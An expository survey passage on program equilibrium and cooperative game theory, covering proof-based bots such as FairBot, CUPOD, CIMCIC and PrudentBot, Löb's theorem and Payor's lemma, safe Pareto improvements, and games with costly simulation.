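FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot each cooperate with programs that use the same approach, even when the code differs. But people writing programs independently may choose different approaches. In 2022, Critch and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, added several more proof-based programs to the options, some of which do the opposite of what their rules suggest.

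### Institutions with readable rules

The programs in that paper represent institutions as well as software, since a company can read another company's bylaws and a government can read another's constitution. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld told Filan that a commitment such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists is specific enough to count as part of a country's source code. He finds the metaphor helpful but concedes that computer scientists like to explain everything as a program and that not everyone enjoys this.

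Critch and colleagues describe how two institutions could use FairBot's circular argument. In their example, each institution has policies and staff that will make it cooperate once it knows the other will. Each inspects the other and attaches its findings to a joint statement, which predicts that both will cooperate. People at both institutions can read the statement and the findings and tell that the other side will cooperate, so both cooperate. The statement works only because the inspections have shown how each side will react; it isn't a contract and adds no penalties.

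Inspection records are much weaker evidence than source code, though, and history doesn't clearly show whether institutions behave this way. Economists have described some currency crises as self-fulfilling, in which investors sell a currency because they expect it to fall. Critch and colleagues cite this work, but they also quote Paul Krugman's warning that such crises are hard to distinguish from ones that poor prospects made inevitable.

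The argument tolerates some uncertainty about the opponent's action. A randomized version of FairBot cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When the limit on proof length is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random draws are independent. With q = 0.95, both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time.

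### Cooperating unless there is proof of defection

Critch and colleagues model a more trusting institution as CUPOD(k), short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection". It defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. CUPOD(k) is RaifBot with a limit on proof length.

Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when the proof-search limit k is large, as do two RaifBots, which have no such limit. This happens even though CUPOD seems more cooperative than FairBot. If its proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, while FairBot guarantees only that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

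The proof follows the one for FairBot. Let d(k) be the sentence "CUPOD(k) defects against a copy of itself". The code guarantees that

□[k] d(k) → d(k),

because a proof of d(k) with at most k characters would make the program defect. This is the assumption of the bounded Löb theorem, so d(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and each player gets 1.

Oesterheld explains the result by calling the actions A and B. A program that plays A if it proves that its opponent plays A, and otherwise plays B, will play A against a copy of itself, whether or not A is the good action.

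At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to discuss in small groups for about five minutes, then predict what FairBot does against its copy. Around 95 percent expected the search to run out and both copies to defect. The poll was informal, but it suggests that designers could easily choose the wrong one of these two programs.

Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to become more transparent to switch first from policies like CUPOD's to policies like FairBot's. Two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If both become more transparent, an expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling. The theorem supports this advice only for institutions that defect only because they predict the other side will, which describes few institutions.

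What happens when FairBot meets CUPOD? With the same limit k for both, Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they listed the question as open. Swapping the labels doesn't settle it, because the proof checker inside both programs stays the same. With unlimited search, filling in the table of worlds gives the outcome they expected:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Real action |
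|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against CUPOD | C | D | D | D |
| CUPOD against FairBot | D | C | C | C |

Everything is provable at world 0, so FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. At world 1, FairBot defects because CUPOD defected at world 0, and CUPOD cooperates because FairBot cooperated at world 0. Both programs act the same way at every later world, so FairBot gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0.

The length-limited match is harder. Mutual cooperation would require FairBot to find a proof of at most k characters that CUPOD's search fails, and mutual defection would require CUPOD to find a similar proof about FairBot. Confirming the conjecture requires showing that neither proof fits within the limit.

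### CIMCIC and the meaning of "implies"

FairBot asks whether the opponent will cooperate. A player deciding what to do might prefer to ask whether the opponent will cooperate *if the player does*. Critch and colleagues turn this question into a program called CIMCIC, for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent". Against an opponent X, it cooperates if it finds a proof of

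(CIMCIC cooperates with X) → (X cooperates with CIMCIC).

When X is a copy of CIMCIC, both sides of the implication that CIMCIC tries to prove are the same sentence. It only has to prove P → P, which takes a line or two and doesn't require Löb's theorem. If the copy has extra spaces, CIMCIC also has to prove that the spaces make no difference, which is still easy. Critch and colleagues nevertheless derive this case from the bounded Löb theorem. They need the theorem for FairBot against CIMCIC, where the two sides differ. A short proof that both programs cooperate would lead each to cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists when k is large.

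CIMCIC is unexploitable. It cooperates only if it has proved that its cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent does too.

The arrow is a material implication, so it is true whenever its first half is false. It does not mean that one action causes the other. If the proof system had a short proof that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, it could also prove that CIMCIC's cooperation implies anything, including DefectBot's cooperation. CIMCIC would find that proof and cooperate, contradicting what the system had proved, so CIMCIC has something like Nesov's chicken rule built in. A sound system therefore contains no short proof that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, even though CIMCIC does defect.

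The same feature of the arrow causes trouble for DIMCID, the mirror image of CIMCIC. DIMCID defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues set its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer, which appears to be wrong for large k. A proof that DIMCID defects needs only a few more lines to become a proof that its cooperation implies the opponent's defection. DIMCID therefore defects if there is a short enough proof that it defects, and the bounded Löb theorem then shows that it defects. The argument uses no facts about the opponent, so with a large k DIMCID defects against everyone. This would also settle the match between FairBot and DIMCID, which the paper lists as an open problem. Both would defect, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects.

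### A length-limited PrudentBot

The most important of the paper's ten open problems for the older theory is whether a length-limited PrudentBot exists. Such a program could drive CooperateBots out of a population by exploiting them, leaving DefectBots with fewer victims. Oesterheld still called the problem open in November 2022.

The difficulty is PrudentBot's test of how the opponent treats DefectBot. A length-limited FairBot passes only if there is a proof that it defects against DefectBot, which requires proving that its search through all strings of up to k characters fails. A proof that checked each string separately would be far too long. But a system with the extra axiom that the ordinary proof system is consistent can prove, for all k, that FairBot never finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Applying this result to a particular k adds only about lg k characters to the proof. So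 if PrudentBot uses the stronger system for this test, as the 2014 version did, a length-limited version looks feasible, at least against FairBot and its own copies. This is only a sketch, and a full proof would have to check all the lengths.

Critch and colleagues raise a similar difficulty by adding a third action to the game, "encroachment", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. A sensible program would cooperate if it could prove mutual cooperation, defect if it could prove only mutual defection, and otherwise encroach. But the search for a proof of mutual defection matters only if the search for a proof of mutual cooperation fails, and proof systems are bad at proving that searches fail.

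Another open problem is whether proof search is fast enough in practice. Oesterheld had criticized it as too slow. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs try strings. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a FairBot written in an existing proof language such as Coq could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer. They also ask how much the two versions could differ. A programmer who puts a particular proof first has to anticipate something about the opponent's design, so the faster program is somewhat less flexible.

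### FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot

In a 2022 note, Oesterheld examines whether programs based on different ideas cooperate with each other. For FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, the proof takes four lines. Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot", and let B be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves each line.

1. □B → A, because FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
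2. A → B, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action.
3. □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too. Line 2 has no box because the ε-grounded FairBot copies the result of its simulation without needing a proof. The match involves at most one simulation, because FairBot never runs its opponent, but that simulation has to wait for FairBot's proof search to finish.

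Since one of the programs is random, B has to mean that this program cooperates whatever the random draws are. Oesterheld represents the draws as an endless string of random bits that the program receives as an extra input. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, the program cooperates outright when the first n bits are all 0, and otherwise runs its opponent. PA can then prove line 2 by cases, without a general theory of probability.

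The proof for CIMCIC is even shorter and doesn't use Löb's theorem. With CIMCIC in FairBot's place, line 2 is the implication that CIMCIC searches for, so CIMCIC cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded FairBot.

### Four programs that cooperate with one another

The original PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot therefore requires only a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where the designer chooses θ. It still requires a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot itself.

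His theorem is then the following:

**If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, then any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium.**

This covers ten matches, four of them between copies. Earlier papers had already covered the matches between copies, FairBot against PrudentBot, and FairBot against CIMCIC. The note adds PrudentBot against CIMCIC and the three matches between the ε-grounded FairBot and the other programs. Each pair is an equilibrium because no program can get more than 3 against any of the four. The proof-based programs never cooperate with a defector, and an ε of at most 2/3 makes cooperation a best response to the ε-grounded FairBot. The copy-checking program cooperates with none of the four.

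The condition on θ comes from the DefectBot test. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability exactly 1 − ε, so it passes if θ is no higher than that. (One proposition in the note puts the case θ = 1 − ε on the defecting side, but its own proof and the theorem both put it on the cooperating side.)

Suppose ε is 0.05 and PrudentBot's designer sets θ to 0.99. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only 95 percent of the time, so it fails the test and PrudentBot defects. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates 5 percent of the time and otherwise copies the defection. PrudentBot averages 1.15 and its opponent 0.95, as if PrudentBot were DefectBot. With θ at 0.95 or lower, both would receive 3.

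A designer who doesn't know the opponent's ε could set θ to 1/3, which works for every ε the theorem allows. PrudentBot would then also cooperate with some opponents it could have exploited, those that provably cooperate with it and cooperate with DefectBot up to two-thirds of the time. Exploiting such an opponent would raise its payoff by at most 1. Refusing to cooperate with an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 lowers its payoff by 1.85, so a low θ is better unless exploitable opponents are much more common.

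Oesterheld ignores length limits for simplicity, so the theorem doesn't establish how large k must be in any of these matches, and for PrudentBot it relies on the unlimited version.

### Payor's lemma

In 2023, Critch published another route to cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a LessWrong post. It uses a lemma by James Payor:

**If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.**

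Löb's theorem starts from a proof of □x → x, while Payor's lemma starts from a proof that x is true if □x → x is *provable*. The lemma's proof has six lines, all provable in PA.

1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1, since PA can check proofs and join them together.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4, because PA can check the proof of line 4.
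6. x, from lines 5 and 3.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a special sentence that refers to its own provability. In the proof of Payor's Lemma, the statement x serves that purpose. This second proof also doesn't use the fact that PA can prove □A → □□A. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, including many in which Löb's theorem fails.

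Critch applies the lemma to a group of three programs, each with its own proof system extending PA. Let E be the sentence "all three cooperate", and let □ᴱP mean that all three systems prove P. Each program follows this rule: cooperate if your own system proves □ᴱE → E. In other words, a member joins in once it has verified that a proof of universal cooperation, accepted by everyone, would be enough to bring it about. Putting the three rules together gives

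□ᴱ(□ᴱE → E) → E.

By Payor's lemma, E is provable, so all three cooperate.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) restates this in terms of trust. A group is trustworthy, in this narrow sense, if verifying that it will cooperate guarantees that it does. If the group cooperates whenever it has verified its own trustworthiness, then it cooperates. Critch counts about six lines of logic in the proof, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem. He adds that three programs which each look for proofs about the others' cooperation would also cooperate, but that showing this takes a longer argument with more nesting.

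One commenter on Critch's post noticed that a member also cooperates if it proves that no proof of universal cooperation exists, because □ᴱE → E is then true by default. The commenter asked why anyone would build such a self-destructive agent. The reply was that this case never arises, because by Löb's theorem a consistent system cannot prove that no such proof exists.

### What the lemma adds

The lemma gives a simpler proof, but in ordinary provability logic it doesn't give a new program. Consider a two-player version of the rule, in which program A cooperates if and only if PA proves "if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates":

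A ↔ □(□A → B).

Commenters on Critch's post showed that A behaves exactly like FairBot. If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so A cooperates. Conversely, if A cooperates, then PA proves □A → B. PA also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that A cooperates. Since A's cooperation is provable, PA proves □A, and B follows. A's condition is therefore equivalent to □B, which is FairBot's rule.

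*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) still finds the new form easier to reason about. To prove that two such programs cooperate, the post assumes that one defects and looks for a contradiction in the worlds below. The contradiction appears two worlds down, compared with four for the version based on Löb's theorem. The author reads the two levels as "I imagine you imagining me". A July 2026 follow-up is titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

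The comments on the 2026 post also propose a PrudentBot in this style. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent would cooperate given a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and would defect given a proof that PrudentBot defects. This replaces the DefectBot test with one about PrudentBot itself, which seems more natural. But the proposal fails against FairBot because PA alone can't prove that FairBot would defect. The 2014 PrudentBot needed PA+1 for its DefectBot test for the same reason.

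Payor's lemma may matter more for agents that hold uncertain beliefs instead of proofs. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that someone can be almost sure that their belief about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. Löb's theorem rules this out because it makes trusting a belief equivalent to already holding it. The post also calls cooperation based on Löb's theorem fragile, since small differences in the strength of the proof systems can determine the outcome. It describes Payor's lemma as easier to extend to probabilities but doesn't give a decision procedure. The 2023 post on probabilistic logic offers a probabilistic version of the lemma, though its author later called the framing "somewhat confused".

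A version for proofs of limited length was also unfinished in 2023. Critch wrote in the comments that he believed one existed, with separate short, medium and long limits for the different boxes, but he hadn't done the calculations precisely. Another commenter proposed a program that tries longer and longer proofs, using the assumption that its own cooperation takes only slightly longer to prove than its opponent's. The commenter claimed, without proof, that two such programs cooperate when their limits are large enough.

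*Acausal normalcy* (2023) cites the lemma to support a broader claim, that programs can reach agreement with much less computation by reasoning about each other than by running nested simulations. A self-referential argument does avoid the chain of simulations, but a short proof can still be hard to find, and the ε-grounded FairBot doesn't have to find one.

### What "robust" means

Oesterheld calls his compatibility theorem reassuring because the four programs cooperate despite differences in approach as well as in wording. But the theorem doesn't define what makes a program robust. When he and his co-authors presented later work on simulation at a AAAI conference, a game theorist at their poster found it strange that nobody had formalized robustness. Nash equilibrium has an exact definition, as does trembling-hand equilibrium, a stricter concept that allows for small mistakes. Oesterheld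 agrees that "robust program equilibrium", a phrase he used as the title of a paper, has no such definition.

One difficulty is deciding which differences a program should tolerate. Extra spaces are clearly harmless, but Oesterheld doesn't think it's clear how severely a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates only 95 percent of the time. He expects the answer to depend on the game. Filan also wants a program to work with a broad range of others and to fail gently.

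Oesterheld answers the game theorist that the programs people call robust respond more to what the opponent does than to how its code is written. He compares this with a debate in decision theory about which tests of a theory are fair. Filan's example is a person who punches anyone using one particular decision theory and gives everyone else $1 million. Most people would agree that a fair test should depend on what the agent chooses and not on the theory behind the choice. Oesterheld accepts this condition but doesn't think it is sufficient.

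Filan points out that even "behavior" is hard to define. One program might cooperate if its text matches its opponent's and otherwise defect, while another defects if the texts differ and otherwise cooperates. Although they seem to follow the same rule, each cooperates only with its own text, so they behave differently toward the same opponents, and a program that responds only to behavior could treat them differently. Filan suggests comparing only how they act toward impartial programs, which requires a recursive definition of "impartial" that starts from a simple case. Oesterheld says his later paper with Cooper and Conitzer partly addresses this with a recursive definition of simulation-based programs.

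Responding to behavior also doesn't guarantee cooperation, as two unlimited CUPODs show.

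## Delegation, private information and the cost of simulating, 2021–2024

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everybody knows which outcome the programs should aim for. Players also know each other's payoffs, and most of the theory lets them read or run each other's programs without penalty. Between 2021 and 2024, several researchers worked out what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

### Duke, Carnegie Mellon and a research agenda

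Much of this work came from Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, his doctoral adviser. In May 2021, when both worked in Duke University's computer science department, they presented *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* at a conference on autonomous agents. A journal published a longer version in October 2022, which lists them at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon. In their research agenda, *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), they call for a game theory of agents that others can copy, read and simulate. They want to know how a learning system could come to cooperate with near-copies of itself, how an agent should reason when it might be a simulation, and how players can settle on one good equilibrium when there are many.

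They argue that such a theory would matter even if every AI system had nearly the right goals. Suppose two systems jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part. Each system's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, which they split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but a system that drops to 6 gets 10. Whenever they tie above 0, either system can gain 1 by dropping one level. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus an arbitrarily small part of the payoffs without changing the result.

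### The designer's question and the program's question

Writers on LessWrong had asked how a program should decide when others can predict it, whereas academic researchers mostly ask which program a designer should submit. Conitzer and Oesterheld call the program's viewpoint "internal" and the designer's "external". The designer's question is easier because nobody reads the designers' minds, so ordinary game theory applies to their choices.

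This approach leaves open how the program itself should reason. The copy-checking program, for example, doesn't compare options, and only the person who submitted it has to be rational. Conitzer and Oesterheld would like a learning system to discover that it can use something like the ε-grounded FairBot. In experiments with program games, standard learning algorithms have tended to reach mutual defection instead.

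In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that taking the designer's viewpoint makes the problem less philosophical. But he adds, "I feel like the connections here aren't fully settled." He doesn't know exactly what the designer's choice corresponds to from the program's point of view. Nearly all the papers discussed below take the designer's viewpoint.

### Improving on an unknown outcome

Copy-checking programs can enforce almost any agreement, but the players have to reach the agreement first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that both will refuse the toss if each expects the other to swerve. Even a driver who doesn't expect this has a reason to pretend to.

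Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2021 paper offers a way to improve the outcome without settling this disagreement. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both will have one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war. (It costs each country 3 in the full draft of December 2021, which the numbers here follow, and 5 in the conference version.)

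The parliaments trust their representatives to play well but can't predict what they will do. They could let the representatives play as they see fit. Or each parliament could tell its representative to leave the army at home, on condition that the other parliament does the same, and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were a war. A contract could do this by paying the representatives according to the middle column below.

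| Who demands the desert | Countries' payoffs with armies | Representatives' rewards without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers with or without armies, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3; otherwise nothing changes. Both parliaments can therefore accept the new instructions, even if each is convinced the other side would have backed down.

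For example, the armed game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each representative demands the desert with probability 1/4. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. With the new instructions, the same behavior raises that average to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities to see that the change can't hurt them.

### The definition and its assumptions

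A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer also count outcomes that leave everybody equally well off. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play game G. A second game G′, which uses some or all of the same actions but may reward the representatives differently, is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i, with certainty.

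The payoffs uᵢ are those of the original players. "With certainty" means that the inequality holds however the representatives play, subject to two assumptions about them:

- They never play a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action from the game doesn't change how they play.
- They play isomorphic games in corresponding ways, once the strictly dominated actions are gone. Two games are isomorphic if one can turn the first into the second by renaming actions and, for each player, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

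In the desert example, the first assumption reduces the original game to its armed version, and the second links armed demands to unarmed demands. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that one game is a safe Pareto improvement on another exactly when a link of this kind matches each outcome of the old game only with outcomes of the new game that are at least as good for every player.

They also prove that players can reach these improvements in a program game. The programs need one unusual instruction, "play this game as well as you can", which hands the decision to the representative. The theorem is then the following:

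**If default play guarantees every player at least their minimax value, then any safe Pareto improvement is the outcome of some program equilibrium.**

In the example, each country's program has its representative play the unarmed game if the other program is analogous, and otherwise send the army and demand the desert. A country that submits any other program faces an army and gets at most 0, its minimax value. This construction has the same weakness as the copy-checking program, because someone has to decide which programs count as analogous.

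The assumption about isomorphic games is also open to question. Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate using labels and context, which the payoffs don't include. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the game's description could include any relevant context, but they don't formalize this. The assumption seems safer for software than for people. A human representative who knows that no soldiers will die might demand the desert more readily, even if the contract imposes the same penalty.

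The assumption also has to allow for games with symmetries. Renaming rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock is an isomorphism from Rock–Paper–Scissors to itself. If representatives had to respect every such renaming, a representative that played rock would also have to play paper. The assumption therefore requires only that *some* isomorphism relates their play in two isomorphic games. This is enough, because if one isomorphism between two games improves every outcome, all the others do as well.

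Under these assumptions, deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large games. If a game has several such improvements, the players may also disagree about which to adopt. They then face the problem of choosing an equilibrium again, although they now disagree only about how to divide a gain.

### When only one player can commit

A single player can sometimes bring about the improvement. In another example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource that Robot 2 controls. Robot 1 always does better by stealing as much of the resource as it can, so Robot 2 restricts access, which slows both robots down. If Robot 1's owner publicly instructs it not to steal, Robot 2 no longer needs to restrict access.

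But using the resource honestly changes the relative payoffs of the projects, so Robot 1 might now choose a different one. To prevent this, the owner also has to tell Robot 1 to value each combination of projects as it would if it were stealing. The robots should then choose the same projects as before, and both owners gain at least 1 whatever those projects are.

| Projects chosen by Robots 1 and 2 | Owners' payoffs with theft and tight control | Owners' payoffs with honest use and free access |
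|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

One may object that an owner who alone can commit has no reason to consider the other side's interests. Robot 1's owner could commit to honest work on Project 2, and Robot 2's best reply would give Robot 1's owner 5, the best outcome in the last column. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may resist this pressure. Many people would rather lose money than reward a bully, and a player who expects to meet others later may want a reputation for refusing. These reasons for resisting don't apply to a change that benefits both sides.

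### Renegotiation between programs

The parliaments in the desert example cannot say how likely war is. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players who have such beliefs and choose the program with the highest expected payoff. It defines a safe Pareto improvement more broadly, as a transformation of the players' programs that leaves everyone at least as well off, whichever programs they started with.

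They construct such transformations using a method they call renegotiation. Each player starts with a default program and adds a rule for revising its result. If the default programs would produce a wasteful outcome, and both players' rules allow the same improvement, the programs play the improved outcome instead.

Suppose two programs divide $10, and each can demand $2, $5 or $8. If the demands add up to more than $10, neither gets anything. If both demand $8, they get nothing by default, but with renegotiation they could fall back on $5 each. A designer might worry that this fallback encourages the opponent to demand $8, since a clash could now leave it with $5 instead of nothing.

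DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on their beliefs, players still prefer programs that renegotiate. They are willing to renegotiate at least until each player gets the lowest payoff they could receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. Here the efficient divisions are $8 and $2, $5 each, and $2 and $8, so each player can count on at least $2, but renegotiation doesn't guarantee them more. A fallback of $2 each would leave $6 unclaimed, but the players wouldn't have to agree on what counts as a fair division.

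### Tokens and side payments

The desert example works because the countries have harmless substitutes for their armed actions, and because representatives will accept made-up payoffs. But players who act for themselves won't treat a harmless outcome as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld deal with this by adding a "token game". Both players commit in advance to what they will do for each pair of words, and then each writes a word on a piece of paper. The words have no meaning apart from these commitments.

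Their example is a version of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects a concession by default. But a concession produces a total payoff of 8, more than any other outcome, and the players can share it if they can pay each other.

| | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
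| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every number in the last column is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the token game is isomorphic to ordinary Chicken. If Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 concedes, which pays Player 1 8 and Player 2 0, and Player 1 then gives Player 2 3. If both write "dare", they really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. The players can't eliminate the risk of a crash, because the token game has to preserve the original incentives.

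Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the tokens. This makes a safe Pareto improvement possible in essentially every game in which the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. In their experiments on randomly generated games, the new methods, particularly side payments, produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did.

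The same reasoning can guide someone who doesn't play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a person who decides whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or each receive $5. Without knowing how they would play Chicken, this person may be unable to rank the two options. But if another game corresponds to Chicken and improves every outcome, it is a better choice than Chicken, whichever equilibrium Alice and Bob would have reached.

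### Paying to simulate

In the work described so far, simulating an opponent takes time but is otherwise free. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer let one player pay a price c to learn what the other will do before choosing their own action. The simulation also reveals the results of any random draws, so the player who pays can always make the best reply. The other player knows they may be simulated but can't simulate in return.

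They find that if the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other, the option to simulate the untrusted player can create an equilibrium that is better for both. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld's agenda, Player 1 can give Player 2 $10, which triples to $30, and Player 2 can then return some of it. If Player 2 returns $15, Player 1 gains $5 and Player 2 gains $15. But Player 2 does better by keeping everything, so without simulation Player 1 gives nothing.

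Now suppose Player 1 can simulate Player 2 for $1, and Player 2 either returns $15 or keeps everything. If Player 1 always simulated, Player 2 would always return the money, so simulating would waste the $1. If Player 1 never simulated, Player 2 would never return the money. Both players randomize in the cooperative equilibrium. Let s be the probability that Player 1 simulates rather than giving blindly, and q the probability that Player 2 returns the money.

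- Player 2 gets 15 by returning the money and 30(1 − s) on average by keeping it. These are equal when s = 1/2.
- Player 1 gets 5q − c by simulating and 5q − 10(1 − q) by giving blindly. These are equal when q = 1 − c/10.

When a simulation costs $1 (c = 1), Player 1 simulates half the time and Player 2 returns the money 90 percent of the time. Player 1 gains $3.50 on average and Player 2 gains $15, whereas both gained nothing before. Player 1's average gain is 5 − 1.5c dollars, so this equilibrium disappears once a simulation costs more than about $3.33.

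| Price of a simulation | How often Player 2 returns the money | Player 1's average gain | Player 2's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 95% | $4.25 | $15 |
| $1 | 90% | $3.50 | $15 |
| $3 | 70% | $0.50 | $15 |
| $4 | no cooperative equilibrium | $0 | $0 |

A lower simulation cost makes Player 2 cheat less often, because Player 2 has to cheat just often enough to make simulation worth its cost. It doesn't lead Player 1 to simulate more often. The original equilibrium, in which Player 1 gives nothing and Player 2 would return nothing, still exists at every positive cost.

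### How simulation can hurt both players

Kovařík and colleagues also show that the option to simulate can leave both players worse off, as in the following guessing game. Player 2 chooses heads or tails, or declines to play, in which case both get 0. If Player 2 plays, Player 1 guesses the choice, and the winner gets 3 while the loser gets −1. Without simulation, each wins half the time and averages 1, so Player 2 prefers to play.

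If Player 1 can simulate Player 2 for 0.2, Player 2 can no longer rely on unpredictability. In the only equilibrium, Player 2 declines to play 90 percent of the time and Player 1 simulates half the time. On average, Player 1 gets 0.1 and Player 2 gets 0. Player 1 would like to promise never to simulate, but Player 2 would have no reason to believe the promise.

Trading firms face a similar danger. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld notes that their programs play something close to a zero-sum game, so the firms don't want competitors to know how the programs work. Simulation helps a player who wants others to predict its behavior, as in the trust game, and hurts a player who needs to surprise them. Many real situations involve some of each. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard in general to decide whether simulation introduces an equilibrium that both players prefer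 to every equilibrium without it.

### The trust game from the inside

The calculation for the trust game compares the average payoffs of different ways to play, from the designer's viewpoint. Conitzer and Oesterheld also consider the viewpoint of Player 2's program when it finds $30 in its account. If it is in a simulation, it should return the money, because otherwise the real Player 2 will receive nothing. If it is in the real game, it does better by keeping everything. Its best choice therefore depends on how likely it is to be in a simulation.

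Philosophers disagree about such probabilities. Suppose an opponent has a 1/2 chance of simulating an agent once before the agent acts for real. When the agent is about to act, how likely should it think it is that the opponent never runs a simulation? "Halfers" say 1/2, because nothing has happened to change the original odds. "Thirders" say 1/3, because the agent faces the decision twice if there is a simulation and only once if there isn't. The puzzle is equivalent to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice without remembering any earlier awakening.

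The answer that leads to better decisions depends on the decision theory. To a first approximation, thirders do well with causal decision theory and halfers with evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence of what it does on other occasions. A designer can avoid the dispute by calculating each program's average payoff in advance, but a program that has to reason for itself cannot. The probability it needs also depends on how often the opponent simulates, which is part of the equilibrium.

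### Disclosing secrets on condition

All the examples above assume that players know each other's payoffs. In practice, a country may not know how strong its rival's army is, and a company may not know how much a deal is worth to its partner. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton addressed this problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) by letting players use programs that can condition both what they reveal and what they do on the other players' programs.

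An invented dispute between Row and Column over $10 shows why the condition matters. Column makes one offer, and Row either accepts it or fights. A fight costs each side $2, and the winner takes the $10. Row is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance, and only Row knows which. After the cost of fighting, Row's expected gain from a fight is $7 if strong and $1 if weak.

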